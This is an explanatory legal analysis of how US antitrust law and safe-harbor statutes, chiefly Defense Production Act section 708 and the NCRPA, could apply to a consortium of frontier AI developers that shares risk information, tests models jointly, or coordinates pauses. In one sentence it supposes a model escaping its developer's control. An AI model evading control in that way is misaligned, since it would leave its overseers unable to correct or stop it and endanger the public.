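# Antitrust safe harbors in US statutes as models for a frontier AI safety consortium

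## What antitrust law means for an AI safety consortium

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, on the view that buyers get lower prices and better products when companies compete than when they agree on how hard to compete. Congress has made statutory exceptions called safe harbors, which remove or reduce antitrust liability for conduct that meets stated conditions. It has written them for companies that cooperate in defense production, research and the drafting of technical standards.

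Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, want similar clarity for work on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked federal regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the antitrust laws permit. The policy researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025) explains the reasoning behind such requests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A developer that slows down to test its model may lose ground to a less careful rival, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer a slower pace. Cooperation could break that pattern, but it would have to take place between direct competitors.

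### The five activities of a consortium

A little of this cooperation exists already. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. The proposals go further. "Frontier AI safety consortium" here means a body of competing developers that carries on five activities:

1. Sharing risk information: members tell one another about dangerous capabilities, safety incidents, near misses and methods of reducing risk.
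2. Jointly testing unreleased models: members, or testers whom they appoint together, examine each other's models before the public can use them.
3. Setting a common safety standard and certifying against it: members agree what a safe model must do, and the consortium certifies the models that comply.
4. Coordinated delay: members agree to postpone or limit the training or release of models.
5. A release veto: the consortium can stop one of its members from releasing a model.

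Coordinated delay holds back every member at once. A release veto holds back a single company while its rivals go on selling.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act and its two tests

The main legal obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, as the section is titled in the U.S. Code, declares every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade illegal and makes it a felony. The penalty is a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, or up to $1 million, ten years in prison, or both for an individual. In practice the Justice Department reserves criminal charges for plain cartel conduct such as price fixing and bid rigging.

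Read literally, section 1 would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and cited an English case from 1711 to show how judges had long dealt with the problem. In that case, the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time and in a limited area. The promise somewhat reduced competition, but few people would have paid a fair price for a bakery without it, and the court upheld the promise. American courts have likewise read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they use two main tests to identify them.

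Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal, and the defendants may not argue that the agreement did no harm or that they had good reasons for it. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to divide up a market or limit output usually fall under the same rule. The rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court called output limits ordinarily illegal per se but declined to apply the rule, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints.

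Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm in a defined market. The defendants may then offer a procompetitive reason for the agreement, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them, so it matters a good deal which test applies. Courts use an intermediate "quick look" test for arrangements whose harm is obvious to anyone who understands basic economics.

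### Which test each activity probably faces

No court has yet decided how these tests apply to safety work among AI developers, so any answer is a forecast from older cases. A top US official said in September 2026 that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

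Courts would very probably judge the sharing of risk information under the rule of reason, since a report that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards doesn't reveal next year's prices to rivals. The antitrust risk arises when companies share commercial information along with technical information. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples, since competitors who know them can coordinate without making an agreement. Exchanging information can also be an offense by itself. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in a case against turkey producers, whom the plaintiffs accuse of trading confidential price data through a service called Agri Stats and using it to cut supply. The complaint, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes it, includes a rule-of-reason claim based on the exchange of sensitive information. The department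 took no position on the merits.

State enforcers are wary too. In a joint comment summarized by the law firm Wiley Rein in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), the attorneys general of California, ten other states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries. They also oppose automatically protecting an information exchange just because its data are old, aggregated or passed through an intermediary. Routing reports through a neutral secretariat would therefore strengthen a consortium's case but would not guarantee protection.

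Joint testing looks much like ordinary research cooperation. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, told the federal agencies that safety testing and standards work should ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks most collaboration of this kind would probably survive a challenge. Testing unreleased models is somewhat harder to defend, because a rival who tests one learns what its maker is about to sell. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason, although trade secrecy would also explain it.

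Courts also start from the rule of reason when they judge a common standard. The risk grows if companies need certification to do business. If members agree not to deal with anyone who lacks a certificate, or write the standard so that a particular rival cannot meet it, plaintiffs will call this a boycott, and courts have condemned some boycotts per se. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) described a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

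Courts could well apply the per se rule to coordinated delay, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to limit output by not developing or releasing products. The consortium's lawyers would have only weak arguments for treating it differently.

A release veto is no safer legally when it affects only one company, because it gives that company's rivals a say in whether it may sell. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, counts agreed refusals to produce certain products among the boycotts that are usually illegal per se. The members' best argument would come from the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which descends from the bakery case. It allows a restraint that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. The members could argue that testing is pointless if a model that fails may go on sale the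 next day. But the veto is hard to present as necessary, because they could instead test the model, give the results to its developer and let the developer decide whether to release it.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, contains the most developed design for a coordinated delay. In the first of its five steps, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers, once notified, also pause work on similar models. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes only after the models reach defined safety thresholds.

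Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The assessments of risk in the table are Felstead's.

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, with per se treatment a real danger |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts between each developer and one auditor | Intermediate: one developer's failed test still halts its rivals |
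| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None, because obeying a legal duty is no conspiracy |

The top two rows differ because of the word "conspiracy" in section 1. A company doesn't break antitrust law by deciding alone to hold back a model, and neither do several companies that hold back in parallel, each for its own reasons. A plaintiff must prove that they agreed. A decision made alone can be hard to separate from an agreement. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. OpenAI can stop competing on its own. But assisting, as Felstead observes, presumably needs the rival's consent, and the promise could then become an agreement.

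A developer that pauses alone achieves little, however. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on extreme technological risks, called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each feature that keeps developers from cheating is also evidence for a plaintiff. A written commitment records the terms of the agreement, and notices of failed tests are messages between competitors about their products. Verification creates inspection records, and penalties for defection show that the members meant to bind each other. Successful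 cartels need the same features, because they too collapse when members can cheat undetected.

Without such a record, a plaintiff has to infer the agreement from other facts. Subscribers did this in September 2026 when they sued four developers over an alleged slowdown pact, which *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes as built largely on public statements.

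Keeping its rules informal is a poor way for a consortium to reduce antitrust risk. The engineers' society in *Professional Engineers* claimed it had never enforced its rule against competitive bidding, but the trial court found that the society and its members had policed the rule by communicating with other members and prospective clients.

### The safety defense in *Professional Engineers*

National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States is also the main reason to doubt that good motives would make a pause lawful. The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who sold designs for bridges, airports and other structures. Its code of ethics barred members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing a fee. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that price competition would push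 engineers toward cheap, hasty work and endanger the public.

The trial court made no finding on whether competition led to dangerous buildings, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint, only arguments about whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. He called the defense that competition itself is dangerous "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people when badly made, and the Court reasoned that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute. It said Congress should hear arguments that an industry is special.

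Developers who defend a coordinated delay would make much the same argument as the engineers, that competition leads to haste, which puts the public at risk. A court that follows the 1978 opinion will not weigh their evidence for this, however strong it is. Escaping the per se rule would therefore help them less than it seems, because they would still have to show a benefit *to competition*, and safety as such is not one. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought that the case arguably bars enforcers and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another was satisfied that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

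The opinion leaves room for some restraints. In a footnote, the Court accepted that judges had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety when these had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to protecting the public. Ethical norms that regulate and promote competition may also be lawful. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but wanted to leave open whether the rule of reason, when applied to professions, could ever count benefits other than competition. For him, it was enough that the ban was far too broad, since it applied even where a client had given several engineers full details of the project. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* builds on this reasoning. It suggests that a professional body modeled on the American Medical Association might forbid its members to build unsafe AI, but claims only that there would be a "colorable"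 argument for the rule of reason if the ban corrected a market failure and did not directly affect price or output. A consortium of companies with power over releases would fit this model less well, because it is not a professional body and its decisions directly affect output.

A more fundamental reply is that the 1978 opinion assumes buyers who can choose among rival offers will look after safety along with price and quality. That assumption holds reasonably well when the buyer bears the danger. But the gravest risks of frontier AI, Felstead notes, are catastrophic and diffuse, and they fall largely on people outside the transaction. A customer may pay for a model whose misuse would harm millions of strangers, and competition for that customer does nothing to protect them. On this view, a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger.

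This argument is weakened by the fact that the engineers' case also involved third parties. People who cross a bridge did not hire its designer, and the Court expressly mentioned harm to the public. Frontier AI differs in the scale of the possible harm and the chance that it would be irreversible. This difference is serious, but the opinion sets no level of danger above which judges may make the decision instead of Congress. Felstead, who is sympathetic to pauses, still concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against one.

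### Who can sue, and what losing costs

A consortium cannot rely on an assurance from a single enforcer. The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. A federal decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust suits.

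Antitrust law attracts private plaintiffs because it offers treble damages. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation recovers three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Plaintiffs have four years to sue. The United States can also claim triple its loss when it is the injured party, for instance as a customer.

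Liability is joint and several, so each member of an illegal agreement is liable for all of the damage. If four developers agreed to delay their models and a jury put subscribers' losses at $200 million, the damages would be trebled to $600 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four. That company could not make the others pay their share, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no such right. If three of them settled early for $20 million each, the fourth would still owe $540 million. Plaintiffs would have trouble putting a price on models that nobody released, but a general counsel may still not want to take the risk.

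Antitrust law can deter even cooperation that would probably survive in court. Agency guidance has also become scarcer. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and only began gathering comments on a replacement in February 2026. Some practitioners think the fear of liability is overdone. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

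### Three things a safe harbor can do

Congress can pass a statute of this type to guarantee that courts judge an activity under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. Developers who share risk information or test models together would probably get the rule of reason anyway, so the statute would mainly give them certainty. The formal change would be larger for coordinated delay, but under *Professional Engineers* courts would not count safety as a benefit unless Congress also told them to.

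A statute can instead reduce the damages through detrebling, which limits a successful plaintiff to its actual loss. The four developers in the example would then face $200 million rather than $600 million. This makes private suits less attractive and a mistake about the law easier to survive, but the conduct stays illegal, and a court can still order the companies to stop.

A statute can also remove liability, through either an exemption or an affirmative defense. Under an exemption, the conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. An affirmative defense defeats liability only if the defendant proves that it met the conditions, so a company may have to produce its records and argue the point before the case ends. The protection a defense gives depends largely on what the conditions are and who decides whether the company has met them. If Congress removes liability only under federal law,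 a state attorney general can try to bring the same case under state law.

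## 1950 to 1975: the Defense Production Act and its supervised agreements

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the government could steer American industry toward military production. Most of the Act relies on commands or subsidies. For example, the president can make a manufacturer fill defense orders before civilian ones, or can lend it money to build a plant. Under Section 708, the government asks competing companies to cooperate voluntarily, and those that agree get protection from antitrust suits. In 1950 that protection was an exemption with very few conditions, but it is now an affirmative defense with a long list of them.

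### The oil agreements and the rewrite of 1975

Under the original section 708, the president could approve voluntary agreements among companies. Whatever the companies did at the government's request under an approved agreement was exempt from the federal antitrust laws. The official who made the request needed the Attorney General's approval, but Congress did not require open meetings, transcripts or proof that a less anticompetitive agreement would have failed.

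Oil companies made the best-known use of the exemption. In 1951 Iran nationalized its oil industry, and its exports soon stopped. American companies with operations abroad joined a voluntary agreement under which a committee pooled information about supplies and tankers and planned how to cover the shortage. They used the agreement again in 1956, when the Suez crisis closed the canal and cut Western Europe's usual route for Middle Eastern oil. Competitors who jointly decide how much oil goes where come close to dividing up a market, so without the exemption the companies would have risked liability under the per se rule.

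The federal government was uneasy about the arrangement early on. In 1952 the Justice Department opened a grand jury investigation into whether several of the same companies had run an international cartel. In 1955 Congress restricted the exemption to agreements about military equipment the Defense Department was buying, though the older oil agreement stayed in force. Congress lifted the restriction in 1969, according to the historical notes in the U.S. Code.

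After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States and its allies founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to share oil in an emergency. Their plan depended on oil companies exchanging supply data and redirecting cargoes, but many members of Congress distrusted those companies by then. In December 1975 Congress gave the international program its own antitrust defense in a separate energy statute and replaced almost all of section 708. It also specified that section 708 would not protect anything done under the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of 1973, the law behind the government's domestic oil controls. These decisions suggest that lawmakers still wanted competitors to cooperate in a crisis but no longer trusted them to do so in private.

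The new section took effect in April 1976. Under its opening provision, the Act gives no one antitrust immunity, and no defense except the one in the section's subsection (j). This shifted the risk to the companies, which now had to prove that they had met the defense's conditions. Congress rewrote the defense again in 1991, and that version still applies.

| | Exemption of 1950 | Defense of 1975 | Defense since 1991 |
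|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Attorney General approves the request | Officials attend meetings, inspect records and monitor | As in 1975, and the government must have "actively supervised" the agreement |
| Motive | Irrelevant | The company must have acted in good faith | The defense fails if the plaintiff shows a purpose of violating antitrust law |
| State antitrust law | No protection | Protection | Protection |
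| Breach of contract | No protection | No protection | Protection in an emergency |

### How the government starts an agreement

The defense applies only to agreements that the president initiates, so companies cannot write an agreement themselves and then ask the government to approve it. The president must first identify a situation that "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to the government's preparations for it. The word "may" makes this requirement fairly easy to meet. President Trump made this finding for munitions in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

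The president may delegate the rest of the work to a Senate-confirmed official. This official needs the Attorney General's approval to approach any company, and must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days beforehand. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure and the president personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary, the official may skip the ten-day consultation but still needs the Attorney General's approval.

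The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates these agreements. Its procedural rules are in eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The responsible official, called the sponsor, sends the Attorney General and FEMA a written proposal that names the purpose and intended participants and gives the factual basis for the finding of a threat. Other departments can issue their own rules, as the Department of Energy did in August 2025 with eCFR's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). A department that wanted to sponsor an AI agreement could use FEMA's rules or take the time to write its own.

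Once the Attorney General approves the proposal, the sponsor calls the companies together to draft the agreement. The sponsor chairs each meeting, and the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission attend or send delegates. The public gets at least seven days' notice in the Federal Register. Any interested person may attend and submit written views. The sponsor must produce a verbatim transcript, which goes to both antitrust agencies and is open to public inspection.

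FEMA's rules let the sponsor close a meeting or withhold a record if the government keeps the information secret for defense or foreign policy reasons, if another statute forbids its disclosure, or if it includes trade secrets or confidential business information. An AI consortium would probably use these exceptions often. A test report on an unreleased model contains trade secrets, and a description of how to defeat the model's safeguards may also be dangerous to publish. Much of the drafting could then happen out of public view, although antitrust officials would still attend.

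### The Attorney General's finding

Before an agreement takes effect, its sponsor must certify in writing that it is necessary for the national defense and send a copy of the certification to Congress. FEMA's rules also require the head of FEMA to approve the certification. The Attorney General, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must then find in writing that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The Attorney General must publish this finding in the Federal Register.

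The test resembles the search for a less restrictive arrangement at the end of a rule-of-reason case. Under section 708, however, the Attorney General applies it before the companies act, and national defense counts as a reason for restraining competition. This would let a consortium avoid the main obstacle in *Professional Engineers*, because section 708 is the kind of exception that the Supreme Court left to Congress.

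The same finding gives the Attorney General a veto. For instance, the Attorney General could not approve a plan by several developers to delay a model if he or she thought that publishing the test results would protect the public equally well.

A voluntary agreement sets the general framework, and a plan of action sets out how the participants will carry it out. Each plan needs its own certification and its own finding from the Attorney General, even if the agreement has already been approved. A consortium could therefore hold a standing agreement on model safety and seek approval of a separate plan for each kind of joint action. Agreements and plans expire after five years unless the officials renew their certification and finding. Before 2009 the limit was two years.

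The fixed waiting periods in this process are short, but the Attorney General has no deadline for either approval. The government used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it can work in a crisis. But an AI model might reach the market before officials finished the process.

### Operating under supervision

After approval, the sponsor must call or approve in advance every meeting at which the participants discuss problems or make decisions. A federal employee must be present, and the antitrust agencies may attend. The sponsor gives those agencies the agenda beforehand and notifies Congress. The meetings are open to the public on the same terms as the drafting sessions.

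A developer can also meet the sponsor alone to hand over information, without the usual notice and attendance rules, as long as the antitrust agencies and FEMA promptly get a copy. This would suit reports of safety incidents, since the developer could inform the government quickly without first describing its problem to competitors.

Participants must keep all records of the agreement for five years, including their messages about carrying it out to one another and to anyone else in their industry. They must agree in writing to let the sponsor, FEMA and the antitrust agencies inspect and copy these records, which then become public unless one of the secrecy grounds applies. Congress also required participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it, so a few leading developers could not easily use section 708 to set terms for smaller rivals they had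 kept out.

The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission monitor whether the participants are following the agreement and whether it is harming competition. They also study the effects on small business and economic concentration, and the Attorney General reports to Congress every year. Either the Attorney General or the sponsor can end or change an agreement at any time, after consulting the other officials. From then on, the companies have no protection for conduct outside the new terms, but they keep their defense for earlier conduct.

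This paperwork would ordinarily help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Under section 708, the companies would admit the agreement and use the same documents to show that they had followed its terms.

### What the defense covers and who must prove it

The defense is available in any civil or criminal antitrust case over action taken to develop or carry out an agreement or plan, so it can defeat a federal prosecution or a private suit for treble damages. Any person who took such action may use it, presumably including an outside laboratory that tested models for the consortium. The defense also applies to state laws similar to the antitrust laws, so state attorneys general could not avoid it by suing under their own statutes. It does not protect against product liability claims, or against claims under the competition law of the European Union and other places where American developers sell their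 models.

The company bears the burden of proof. To defend conduct under a finished agreement, it must show that:

1. the president or a delegate initiated the agreement, and the officials approved it by the proper procedure;
2. the company complied with section 708 and the regulations under it;
3. its action was specified in the agreement or plan, or fell within its scope;
4. the president or a delegate authorized the agreement and actively supervised it.

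A company that has only taken part in drafting need not meet the third condition, since there is no approved text yet.

Companies may have the least control over the active supervision requirement, because it depends on what officials do. Courts apply a similar test when companies claim antitrust protection under a state's regulatory program. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court held that state officials must actually exercise their power to review private decisions. If courts read section 708 the same way, participants might be exposed to antitrust liability if an official sat through the meetings without examining the decisions. An AI agreement would need a sponsor with enough technical staff to understand the test results.

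Conduct outside the agreement gets no protection. Suppose four developers have approval to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and after one session they discuss what to charge business customers. They could use the defense for the testing but not for the conversation about prices, because the defense applies "to the extent" that an action falls within the agreement.

The defense also fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. This is the only point the plaintiff has to prove, and it is hard to prove. Developers who delay a model under an approved plan intend the delay, but that doesn't mean they intend to break the law. Internal messages about using the plan to cripple a smaller rival would be much better evidence.

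The law is less clear about companies that make small procedural mistakes. The 1975 text protected only those who had "fully complied" with the section and its rules, and Congress dropped the word "fully" in 1991. A defendant could argue that it should no longer lose the defense over one missing set of minutes, but cautious lawyers would not want to test this.

In 1991, Congress added a separate defense for breach of contract to section 708. A company sued in federal or state court can argue that the breach was "caused predominantly" by action it took during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement or plan. It must still limit the other side's losses as far as possible. If a developer had promised a customer a new model by June and an approved plan delayed it until September, this defense might help. But the developer would have to show there was an emergency, which section 708 does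 not define. A precautionary delay, agreed before anything had gone wrong, might not qualify.

### Does AI risk count as national defense?

Everything in section 708 depends on a threat to "national defense", a term the Act defines much more broadly than ordinary speech does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the definition includes programs for military and energy production or construction, aid to foreign countries for their armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and activities directly related to any of these. Congress later added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and then, in 2003, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

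The case for including AI is strongest where a model could help someone attack a power grid, a hospital network or a water system. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure covers physical and cyber-based systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. An agreement among developers to test models for such abilities, or to warn one another about them, is directly related to protecting that infrastructure. The same reasoning could extend to models that help terrorists make biological weapons, since the list also includes homeland security.

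Past practice also supports a broad reading of the Act. The Congressional Research Service recounts that presidents of both parties have used it for medical supplies, clean energy, minerals and natural gas. The legal scholar Dan Farber points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that renewable energy is among the Act's defense priorities. Software that can break into military networks seems easier to fit within the Act than wind turbines.

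The Act's definition of national defense does not mention AI, or dangerous technology in general. Many of the harms discussed as AI safety problems, such as fraud, bad medical advice and job losses, have no obvious connection to anything the definition lists. A model that escapes its developer's control could threaten homeland security, but a sponsor would have to explain how, and a general claim that AI might be dangerous would be a weak factual basis. Congress has also tended to widen the definition by naming new subjects. The pending DPA Modernization Act would add public health emergencies, even though two administrations had already used the existing Act against Covid-19. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect the national defense, but it would not add AI to the definition.

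In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries. Grabow's complaint is about subsidies, but a broad definition would also let presidents relax antitrust law for those industries.

Judges have traditionally given presidents wide latitude on questions of defense, and a court might well accept a presidential finding that a certain AI capability poses a threat. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Act's meaning could be disputed years later in a private suit, because the companies would have to prove that officials had approved the agreement in accordance with section 708. A plaintiff could reply that the approval was invalid because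 the agreement had nothing to do with national defense. Another part of the Act protects people who obey a rule, regulation or order that a court later strikes down, but a voluntary agreement is hard to describe as any of these.

An agreement on testing for cyberattack or bioweapon capabilities would probably fit the definition, but a plaintiff could much more easily challenge one on AI safety in general.

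### Could section 708 support a limit on output?

AI developers most need protection for coordinated delay, which fits awkwardly into an Act that Congress designed to increase production. One of the Act's aims, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), is to "maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base". Until 2009, section 708 tied voluntary agreements to preparedness programs and to expanding supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand". Developers who had agreed to hold back their models would have struggled to show that their agreement met those terms.

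In 2009 Congress deleted them. An agreement now has only to "help provide for the national defense", and some threats to national defense require limiting a product or activity. The Attorney General's finding also implies that an approved agreement may restrain competition, since the Attorney General would otherwise have no need to look for a less anticompetitive one.

In 1951 the Federal Reserve used section 708 for a program of voluntary credit restraint, an early precedent for agreements among competitors to sell less of their product. Banks, insurers and other lenders agreed to turn down loans that would add to inflation without serving defense or other essential needs. Congress prohibited new credit agreements under section 708 after June 1952 and removed the prohibition in 1969. It would have had little reason to prohibit such agreements if the section had never covered them.

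Opponents of an AI delay could answer that the lenders held back in one part of the economy so that labor and materials could go to defense production in another. A pause in AI would have no such purpose, and it might deprive the armed forces of better models. Opponents could also point to the title of section 708 in the U.S. Code, which still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply". FEMA's rules still contained the old language about expanding supply in August 2026, seventeen years after Congress had removed it from the statute. The wording of the rules matters somewhat in practice because a company must comply with them to use the defense. But the passage only describes what the president may do, and a regulation cannot restore a limit that Congress has repealed. A careful sponsor would still ask FEMA to update the wording first.

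Section 708 is better read as no longer ruling out limits on output, but requiring each limit to be closely connected to a defined threat. For example, if a model could find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, its developer and others with similar models might agree to wait 60 days while utilities repaired the flaws. The sponsor could present the delay as critical infrastructure protection, and the Attorney General could check whether 60 days was longer than the repairs required. An open-ended agreement to slow down frontier AI would be much harder to defend, because the threat would be vague and the Attorney General would have trouble finding that nothing less restrictive would do.

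An approved delay would last only as long as the participants wanted it to. FEMA's rules allow any party to leave a voluntary agreement by giving the sponsor written notice, and the rules also void any conflicting term. A clause forbidding members to withdraw during a pause would therefore have no effect, unless the sponsoring department worked under different rules. A developer that was losing customers could give notice and release its model. The other members would learn that it had left, but section 708 would give them no way to stop it. The same right to withdraw would weaken a release veto.

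### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. Section 708, which contains the antitrust protections for voluntary agreements, does not expire with the rest. The termination clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, has listed it among a few exceptions since 1971. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* also describes these protections as permanent.

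The Act's temporary parts were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The president signed a stopgap spending bill into law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law's extensions, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), move the Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026. Negotiators still had no deal on a further spending bill on December 7, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*.

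The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would provide a longer renewal, extending the temporary parts until September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill as of mid-August. In June, a House member filed similar wording with the House Rules Committee (2026) as a proposed amendment to the annual defense policy bill.

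A lapse would still matter for an AI agreement. The president could go on making findings and approving agreements under section 708, but the definition of its central term, national defense, is in a section that would expire. A court might assume that Congress still meant the old definition, or it might use the ordinary meaning of the words, which is closer to military defense. An agreement among missile manufacturers would qualify either way, but an AI agreement whose best argument was critical infrastructure protection might qualify only under the old definition.

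## 1984 to 1993: the research and production act and its limit on damages

Companies that want protection under section 708 must wait for the government to approach them, and officials then attend their meetings. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is much easier to use, because competitors can set up a research venture on their own initiative, send a letter to two agencies and proceed without supervision. But the Act gives them less protection. A venture that meets every condition can still lose an antitrust case, although it will usually owe less than half of what it otherwise would.

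### Japan and the act of 1984

In the 1960s and 1970s, federal antitrust policy was hostile to joint research by industrial companies. After a policy review by the Carter administration, the Justice Department softened its position in 1980 with new guidelines, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*. But guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs, so companies that did research together still risked treble damages.

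American electronics makers were losing ground to Japanese ones. From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government helped pay for a project in which five competing companies worked on better ways of making computer chips. Many Americans thought antitrust law was keeping American companies from doing the same. The law review article *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992) cites hearings that two House subcommittees held in 1983 on Japanese technological advances and on research joint ventures as a possible response. According to Felstead, supporters of a new law argued that the threat of lawsuits and of the per se rule was holding back American technology.

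The National Cooperative Research Act became law on October 11, 1984. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* called it "a new antitrust regime" for joint research, but Congress later took a more modest view. The findings in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* state that antitrust law "may have been mistakenly perceived" as an obstacle to useful cooperation, and that clarifying it would help. On that account, the 1984 act mainly reassured companies that they could do what was already lawful. AI developers are asking for similar reassurance about testing and information sharing.

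The 1984 act covered companies that developed a product together, but not those that went on to manufacture it together. By 1992 some academics and business leaders were saying this was too narrow. In June 1993 Congress added "the production of a product, process, or service" to the list of protected purposes and gave the law its present name. It also told the Attorney General to report every year for six years on the ventures that had filed notices and on any federal antitrust cases against them. In 2004 Congress extended the act again, to organizations that write technical standards.

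The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* summarizes the debate over the policy. Supporters said that joint research allows work too expensive for one company, while opponents said that it weakens the competition that produces new ideas.

### What a venture gets without filing anything

The current text is in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, sections 4301 to 4306 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. It contains two main protections, only one of which requires a venture to file a notice.

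Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, even if it has filed no notice. They may not treat it as illegal per se, and they must consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", including the effects on research and development as well as on finished products. The same applies to claims under state laws similar to the antitrust laws, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the rule of reason by suing in a state court.

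For joint testing, this guarantee mostly saves members an argument at the start of a case. It doesn't help them with *Professional Engineers*, because the factors a court must consider are those "affecting competition", and public safety isn't one of them. A testing venture would do better to show that it lowers each developer's costs, or that customers get more reliable products.

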